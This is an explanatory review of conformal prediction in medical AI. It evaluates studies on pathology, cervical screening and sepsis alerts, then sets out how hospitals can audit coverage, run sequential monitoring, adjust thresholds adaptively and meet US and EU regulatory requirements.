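In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran one of the larger early medical tests of the method. They trained a model to find cancer in prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and calibrated cancerous and benign biopsies separately, with a target coverage of 99.9%. The main test used 794 biopsies from 123 men whose data were not used in training.

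Prediction sets reduced the model's errors from 14, including ten missed cancers, to one, a cancer labelled benign. The model gave 618 biopsies the correct single label and flagged 175 (22%) for a pathologist by giving them both labels. Most of the improvement thus comes from passing the model's likely mistakes to a pathologist. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined accuracy of the model and pathologist by assuming expert-level accuracy on the flagged cases, and did not have a pathologist use the system.

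The calibration data also cannot support the 99.9% figure. An average guarantee at that level needs at least 999 cases of each kind, but the study had 366 cancerous biopsies and 471 benign ones. The study's formula leaves out the "+ 1" for the new case, so it could exclude cancer whenever a biopsy's score for cancer was higher than all 366 calibration scores. The rank argument then supports a guarantee of at most 366/367, or 99.7%. Even this is optimistic, because the calibration biopsies came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man tend to be alike. In the test, the method missed one of 354 cancers, which is compatible with a true miss rate above 1%.

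Olsson and colleagues also assembled 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. The prediction sets left out the correct label for three of them, so coverage was 98%. But the model gave a single label to just 36 biopsies, and all three errors were among these, so 8% of its single labels were wrong. The sets still worked well as a warning system, since the model without them got 44 of the 179 wrong.

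Grading the cancers was much harder. At an 80% target, only 37% of the cancerous biopsies received a single, correct grade, and 43% received several grades. This partly reflects disagreement among specialists. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the prediction sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes.

#### Sets compared with four experts

The prediction sets in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) matched experts less well. The data were small image tiles from cervical smears at one hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each of 438 test tiles as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or an artefact. The test slides were separate from those used for training and calibration, but there was no test at another hospital.

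Hagos and colleagues compared three conformal methods on three neural networks. With a 95% target, the two methods that add up probabilities produced sets that included the experts' majority label for 94% to 98% of tiles. The third method, which uses the simple score from the first section's example, reached only 89% to 93%. A change in the mix of labels may explain part of this shortfall, since severe abnormalities made up 3.6% of the calibration tiles and 8.9% of the test tiles.

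On average, between 18% and 37% of the labels in a set were ones that no expert had chosen, depending on the method and network. The set matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of tiles. Set size was sometimes a better guide to disagreement among the experts. In the best case, the number of labels in the set equalled the number of different labels from the experts for 93% of tiles, but the labels themselves matched for only 29%.

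These results are consistent with the coverage guarantee, which concerns only whether the set contains the true label and allows any other labels alongside it. But they mean that a doctor cannot treat every label in the set as a serious possibility. If "severely abnormal" appears in many sets without good reason, women may have unnecessary follow-up examinations, or doctors may learn to ignore the warning.

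### How people use the sets

*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) reviewed 14 clinical applications and found that most had no input from practising clinicians. Two controlled experiments have since tested how people make decisions with prediction sets, but both used members of the public and everyday tasks.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to get no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The tasks were to recognise objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, and types of names in sentences. The fixed lists and conformal sets had similar coverage, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

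People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists of three answers, but the model's top answer was right 67% of the time. The model on its own was also more accurate than people with prediction sets at classifying names. On some kinds of objects that the model recognised poorly, people with prediction sets were less accurate than people with no help. If the same happened in medicine, a model that recognised one disease poorly could make doctors worse at recognising it.

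Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should. But they saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. Doctors often learn the true diagnosis much later or never.

The second experiment was less favourable to conformal sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label photographs, choosing each label from a list of 1,000 categories. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people did no better with conformal sets than with the other predictions, and sometimes did worse. On photographs with heavy artificial blur, frost or snow, which made the model less reliable, conformal sets gave some advantage,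 especially when they were small. People tended to rely too much on predictions of every kind.

The choice of photographs may explain part of the difference between the experiments. Zhang and colleagues deliberately showed each person as many images with relatively large sets as with small ones, although more than half of the sets in their ordinary image pool held at most one label. A doctor using the system on consecutive patients might see small sets much more often. Cresswell and colleagues drew their test images at random, which is closer to ordinary use.

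Neither experiment measured the outcomes that matter most in a hospital, such as missed emergencies and unnecessary tests. A trial with clinicians would need to measure these outcomes and compare prediction sets with the model's top diagnosis and a calibrated probability, which hospitals could show instead.

### Sepsis alerts in San Diego

COMPOSER, a sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego, uses a conformal method in daily care, although it does not produce prediction sets. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which estimates a patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data.

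Before giving a sepsis risk score, COMPOSER checks whether the patient's data resemble reference cases with or without sepsis. A neural network turns the data into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the lists for each reference group. If at most 5% of the cases in each group are as unusual as the new patient, COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score. This test uses only the patient's features, whereas a prediction set depends on how well each possible diagnosis fits the patient.

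The 5% is not guaranteed for new patients either, because Shashikumar and colleagues took the reference cases from the training data and chose which to keep by searching for good performance. New patients are therefore not exchangeable with the reference cases. In the paper's tests, COMPOSER rejected 14% to 28% of hours without sepsis and 7% to 14% of hours with it.

COMPOSER was tested on later patients in San Diego and on patients at a separate hospital system, Emory. In Emory's intensive-care units, it had a reported 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. That network also lacked COMPOSER's special treatment of old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conformal test. The plain network's figures are also hard to reconcile. If 23% of its alarms were correct, as reported, it would have given about 0.09 correct alarms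 per patient-hour, but only 3% of hours counted as septic.

#### Did the alert save lives?

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments, before and after COMPOSER began alerting nurses in December 2022. In the five months afterwards, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference corresponding to 22 deaths.

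Most of this estimate depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The prediction accounted for season, age, severity and other factors, and it may be right, but there was no comparison group of similar patients without the alert during the same period. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

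The definition of sepsis is another problem because it required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and the alert encouraged staff to consider both. If staff began treating milder infections more often, the sepsis group would grow and its mortality would fall even if no patient's chance of survival improved. The number of sepsis patients did rise from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though winter could also explain this. Severity at the start of sepsis was similar in both periods, which makes a large effect less likely.

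Treatment did become more consistent, with 53% of patients receiving all the recommended steps, compared with a predicted 48%. When nurses said they would notify a doctor at once, patients also got antibiotics sooner. These results make a benefit plausible, but they reflect the complete alert, including the risk model and the training of nurses. To find out what the conformal test contributed, the hospital would have had to compare alerts with and without it.

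### Common misreadings and criticisms

Hullman lists four misconceptions about conformal prediction in medical papers. The most common is probably that coverage applies to each patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% set containing diseases B and D means the patient has B or D with 95% probability. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised medicine. In the embolism example, overall coverage was 90%, but sets with both answers were always right and sets with only "no embolism" were right 87% of the time. The probability that the set is right can differ just as much between patients who have the same set.

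The usual score measures only how well a diagnosis fits the model's output. A second misreading is to treat it as a measure of how unusual a patient is, and so to expect that unfamiliar patients automatically get larger sets. A model can be confident about an image unlike any in its training data. When Hagos and colleagues gave their cervical models images of bone marrow, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. A hospital that wants to detect unfamiliar cases needs a separate test for them, as in COMPOSER.

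Some papers also describe newer conformal methods as robust to differences between hospitals without further assumptions. Hullman replies that even the least demanding of these methods requires the user to choose in advance which kinds of change it should withstand. For example, reweighting by patient features assumes covariate shift.

The fourth misconception comes from critics, who argue that prediction sets are unreliable within subgroups or when the patient population changes. Hullman agrees that this is true of the simplest version but objects to dismissing the whole approach, because other versions handle separate diagnoses, groups and some kinds of shift. The criticism still applies if hospitals use the simplest version. Hagos and colleagues used one threshold for all four labels in each of their tests, which gives no guarantee for severe abnormalities.

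*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced users may rely on too few calibration cases because the average guarantee holds for any number of them. It argues that conformal prediction is still useful with a large calibration set and a guarantee for the calibration cases actually drawn.

In their lung cancer study, Yaseen and colleagues write that the guarantee holds at any sample size. But with an 80% target, ordinary split calibration on 26 patients would leave a 7% chance that true coverage was below 70%. They had too few patients to set any aside for calibration, so they used jackknife+, a leave-one-out method whose general guarantee at this target is only 60% coverage.

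## Checking coverage at each site before and after launch

Most coverage guarantees depend on an assumption about future patients, which for an ordinary threshold is that they will resemble the calibration cases. A hospital cannot establish this in advance, but it can count how often its prediction sets turn out to contain the right diagnosis.

### Coverage on other devices and at other sites

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, developed a model to distinguish melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), ordinary moles and benign keratosis. They trained, calibrated and first tested it on 11,259 images from two collections, mostly taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument. They then applied it unchanged to 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil. Each diagnosis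 had its own threshold, with a 90% target. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Source images | Smartphone images |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Mean labels per set | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Sets with a single label | 51% | 26% |
| Model's accuracy when the set has a single label | 90% | 65% |

The sets grew, but not enough to keep coverage at 90%. A doctor who acted on the single labels would have been wrong more than one time in three, up from one in ten. Coverage also varied more between runs on the smartphone images, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 on the source images.

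The mix of diagnoses changed along with the camera. Moles fell from 70% of the images to 18%, and basal cell carcinomas rose from 5% to 61%, so Shakir and colleagues do not attribute the loss of coverage to the phones alone. But the changed mix can hardly explain the loss alone, because separate thresholds for each diagnosis stay valid under label shift, where only the mix of diagnoses changes. Lesions with the same diagnosis must also have looked different to the model. Some of that difference may come from definitions, since one source collection uses a broader category of benign keratosis.

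Other recent studies found widely varying losses of coverage. The loss was small in the study by You et al., where coverage averaged just under 90% at unseen US hospitals. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found a much larger loss when it tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a 90% target. Four met the target on data from the original source. On a small demonstration sample from a Boston hospital, all five had coverage between 20% and 25%, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two possible answers at random.

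*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tests four conformal methods for pancreatic cancer with a 95% coverage target. In patients from another cohort, the methods covered only 78% to 85%. One method corrected for covariate shift but did no better than the same method without the correction. The method with the highest coverage gave every patient exactly one label, so its coverage equaled the model's accuracy.

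Calibrating on data from a new site can restore coverage there. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports a network with 92% coverage on retinal scans from one new site and 75% on scans from another. Calibrating on 10% of the second site's scans raised its coverage to 95%, but the average prediction set grew from 1.04 labels to 1.91. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the target was 90%, and thresholds calibrated on 1,000 external images gave 90.2% coverage on another 1,000 from the same collection.

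### A local audit

A hospital can run the model silently for a while before launch and check its sets against confirmed diagnoses:

1. Freeze the model and the threshold. Decide on the number of cases, the patient groups and the lowest acceptable coverage before looking at any results.
2. Take consecutive eligible patients, none of them used for training or calibration. Choosing patients whose diagnosis is easy to confirm would make coverage look too good.
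3. Compute each patient's set without showing it to the doctors, so that it cannot influence the diagnosis.
4. Once the diagnosis is confirmed, record whether the set contained it. An empty set is a miss.
5. Report coverage with an interval, the mean set size and the shares of empty and single-label sets, then give the same figures for each group and diagnosis.

With 25 misses among 250 patients, measured coverage is 90%, and the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93%.

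The number of cases depends on how small a shortfall the hospital wants to detect. Suppose that it tests whether coverage is at least 90%, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if coverage is really 85%. The usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The same formula gives about 70 cases if true coverage is 80%, and about 1,470 if it is 88%. An exact binomial calculation requires slightly more cases. With 250 cases, the hospital should raise the alarm at 34 misses, which detects 85% coverage about 76% of the time. With 270 cases and an alarm at 36 misses, the chance of detection reaches 80%.

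A hospital can pass this test even if its true coverage is below 90%. One with 33 misses among 250 patients would pass with measured coverage of 87%, so the report also needs to include the interval.

A hospital can fail the check even if its patients have not changed. If it calibrated on 99 cases, it may have drawn easy ones and had a true coverage of 87% from the start. Whether or not the patients have changed, the threshold is too low for them, and the hospital needs a new one based on more cases.

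#### Groups and diagnoses

Overall coverage can be close to its target even when the sets fail for the patients who matter most. For one model that You and colleagues tested on the US intensive-care data, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the missed deaths accounted for only about nine of the ten percentage points of error that a 90% target allows. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 64% of patients then had sets that included both death and survival.

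Difficult cases also need a separate coverage check. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues designed a method to give wider intervals to patients whose hospital stay is hard to predict, but its coverage in the most difficult fifth was still only 90.9%, against a 95% target.

The sample sizes above apply to each group separately. If 5% of patients have a disease, an audit of 250 patients includes only 12 or 13 of them. Even if the sets are right for all 12, coverage for that disease could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence. The hospital can add older confirmed cases to check one diagnosis, but it must leave them out of the overall coverage estimate. It also has to account for the number of groups it tests. If it tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing is wrong.

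### Combining audits without hiding a site

Hospitals can combine their audits by each sending three counts: patients, misses and total labels in the sets. The totals give the network's coverage and mean set size, and no patient's score leaves a site. Counts for very small groups can still reveal something about individuals, so the network may have to merge those groups.

The totals measure coverage only across the whole network, so they can hide a failing site. If nine hospitals each have 20 misses among 250 patients and a tenth has 70 among 250, the pooled audit finds 90% coverage, although coverage at the tenth hospital is 72%. A larger pooled audit would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

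You et al. found a milder version of this in real data. They calibrated separately for patients with and without a certain measurement, then measured the coverage error in the group where it was larger. For one model, separate calibration reduced this error by 1.9 percentage points when they pooled patients from all the test hospitals, but by less than half a point when they calculated the error within each hospital and then averaged. Much of the pooled gain came from hospitals with too little coverage offsetting hospitals with too much. For another model, a small pooled gain became a small loss, though chance could explain this.

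The network should therefore publish each hospital's count beside the total. It can't use secure aggregation for this, because that would hide the individual counts. If ten hospitals each test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each at 0.5% lowers this to 5%, but each hospital then needs about 460 cases instead of 250 to detect 85% coverage.

### Late and missing diagnoses

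Some diagnoses take months to confirm. If a hospital counts results as they come in, the quick diagnoses dominate, and these may well be the easy ones. It is safer to group patients by arrival date and wait until nearly everyone in a group has a result. The audit then describes patients from several months ago, so the effects of a new scanner will show up late.

After launch, the prediction sets can also affect who gets a diagnosis. If doctors order a scan only when the prediction set includes embolism, they may never discover the embolisms the model left out. An audit based on scanned patients would then show perfect coverage of embolism, no matter how many the model missed.

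The hospital can correct for this if it confirms the diagnosis for a random sample of the patients it would not otherwise check. For example, 400 of 1,000 patients have a confirmed diagnosis from ordinary care, with 20 misses among them. The hospital follows up a random 60 of the other 600 and finds 12 misses. Each of the 60 represents ten patients, so the estimated total is 20 + 120 = 140 misses among 1,000 patients, which is 86% coverage. Counting 32 misses among 460 patients, without this weighting, would have given 93%.

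Not everyone in the follow-up sample needs a scan, since a later check of their medical records may be enough. But the sample has to be random. If doctors choose whom to check based on suspicions they did not record, reweighting cannot fully correct the result.

### Looking at the results more than once

The audit's 5% false-alarm rate assumes a single test at a planned sample size. A hospital that tests each month's new patients at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting all patients to date as new ones arrive also inflates the rate, and a hospital that kept doing so would eventually get a false alarm.

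A sequential test allows the hospital to look after every patient. It keeps a running number that starts at 1:

- After a miss, multiply it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.
- After a success, multiply it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944.
- Raise the alarm if it ever reaches 20.

Each factor is the probability of the result under 85% coverage divided by its probability under 90% coverage. If coverage is really 90%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the number does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound holds however often the hospital checks the number, as long as each new patient's chance of a miss, given the earlier results, is at most 10%.

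If true coverage is 85%, the alarm comes after about 260 patients on average, close to the size of the fixed audit, compared with about 55 patients if coverage is 75%. To keep the false-alarm rate across ten hospitals at 5%, each can use a limit of 200 instead of 20, and the alarm then comes after about 450 patients at 85% coverage.

This test works well for checking a new installation but is slow to detect a later change. After 1,000 patients with 90% coverage, the running number is typically around 1/50,000, and it would take more than 1,000 further patients at 85% coverage to raise it to 20. The usual remedy is to reset the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then detects a change much faster, but it will eventually raise false alarms. With an alarm limit of L, the average wait for a false alarm is at least L patients, so a hospital that monitors for years would choose a limit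 much higher than 20.

### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a hospital could change the threshold after every confirmed diagnosis. You and colleagues mention adaptive conformal inference, a method of this kind that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. It replaces the fixed α with a working level αₜ, which it updates after patient t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

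where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working level by 0.018, which raises the threshold and makes later sets larger. Each success raises the level by 0.002. One miss and nine successes cancel out, so the level settles where about one set in ten misses.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T patients,

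αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T.

The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the method lists every diagnosis, so the next set cannot miss and the level goes up. If it rises above 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and the level goes down. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the share of misses after T patients differs from 10% by at most 0.92/(0.02T) = 46/T, which is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 patients and about half a point after 10,000.

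This requires no assumption about the patients, who can change gradually, suddenly or in the order that is worst for the method. But the guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, not the misses in a particular month, patient group or diagnosis. A useless method could satisfy it by listing every diagnosis for nine patients out of every ten and none for the tenth. If a network uses one adaptive threshold for all its hospitals, the misses can still concentrate at one of them. Each hospital could use its own threshold, but a small clinic might need years to collect 1,000 confirmed diagnoses.

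The method also depends on prompt, complete labels. If results arrive 200 patients late, a threshold that is too low stays uncorrected for those 200. Missing labels are worse, because when nobody discovers the embolisms that the sets missed, the method records too many successes and lowers the threshold, and the sets then miss even more. A hospital where the sets affect which patients get confirmatory testing should not let the method adjust the threshold automatically.

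### When to recalibrate

A new scanner, a different laboratory test, a changed definition of a disease or a new referral agreement can all make new patients' data differ from past patients' data. The hospital should schedule an audit after any of these changes. A new version of the model always requires recalibration, even if it is more accurate, because the old threshold was set using the old model's scores.

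Between audits, the hospital can monitor set sizes, which requires no diagnoses and can reveal a drop in coverage. In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of attacks on computer networks, coverage with a 90% target fell to between 2% and 38% on data from another year, and the share of sets that did not contain exactly one label rose sharply in all 12 trials. The skin-lesion sets gave a similar warning. But for the retinal network, about 95% of the sets contained a single label both at the site with 92% coverage and at the site with 75%. A change in set size is therefore a good reason to start a labelled audit early, but regular audits are still needed when set sizes are stable.

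After a failed audit or a sequential alarm, the hospital should recalibrate on recent local cases and then run a new audit on different patients. Until then, it can raise the threshold or withdraw the sets. Recalibration restores coverage but does not improve the model. If the new sets list nearly every diagnosis, the hospital needs a better model.

### What US and EU rules require

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA says in the draft that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a device's performance after it reaches the market. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the guidance is among the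 agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

The rules on changes to devices are more developed. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer submit its planned modifications in advance, with the methods for developing and testing them and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each. Otherwise, changes to a device in the strictest approval category generally need a supplement to the approval. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the guidance is nonbinding. A plan could plausibly cover local recalibration if it specified the procedure, the minimum number of cases and the audit that a new threshold must pass.

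The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, and requires hospitals to monitor them according to the instructions for use. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

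None of these rules sets a minimum coverage or an audit size. They also add a legal complication to local calibration, because under the Medical Device Regulation anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance can become subject to the manufacturer's obligations. Before the hospital buys the model, it and the vendor should therefore agree on who may change the threshold.

ECRI, a US healthcare safety nonprofit, gives buyers similar advice. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, urges them in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how such devices perform in practice.
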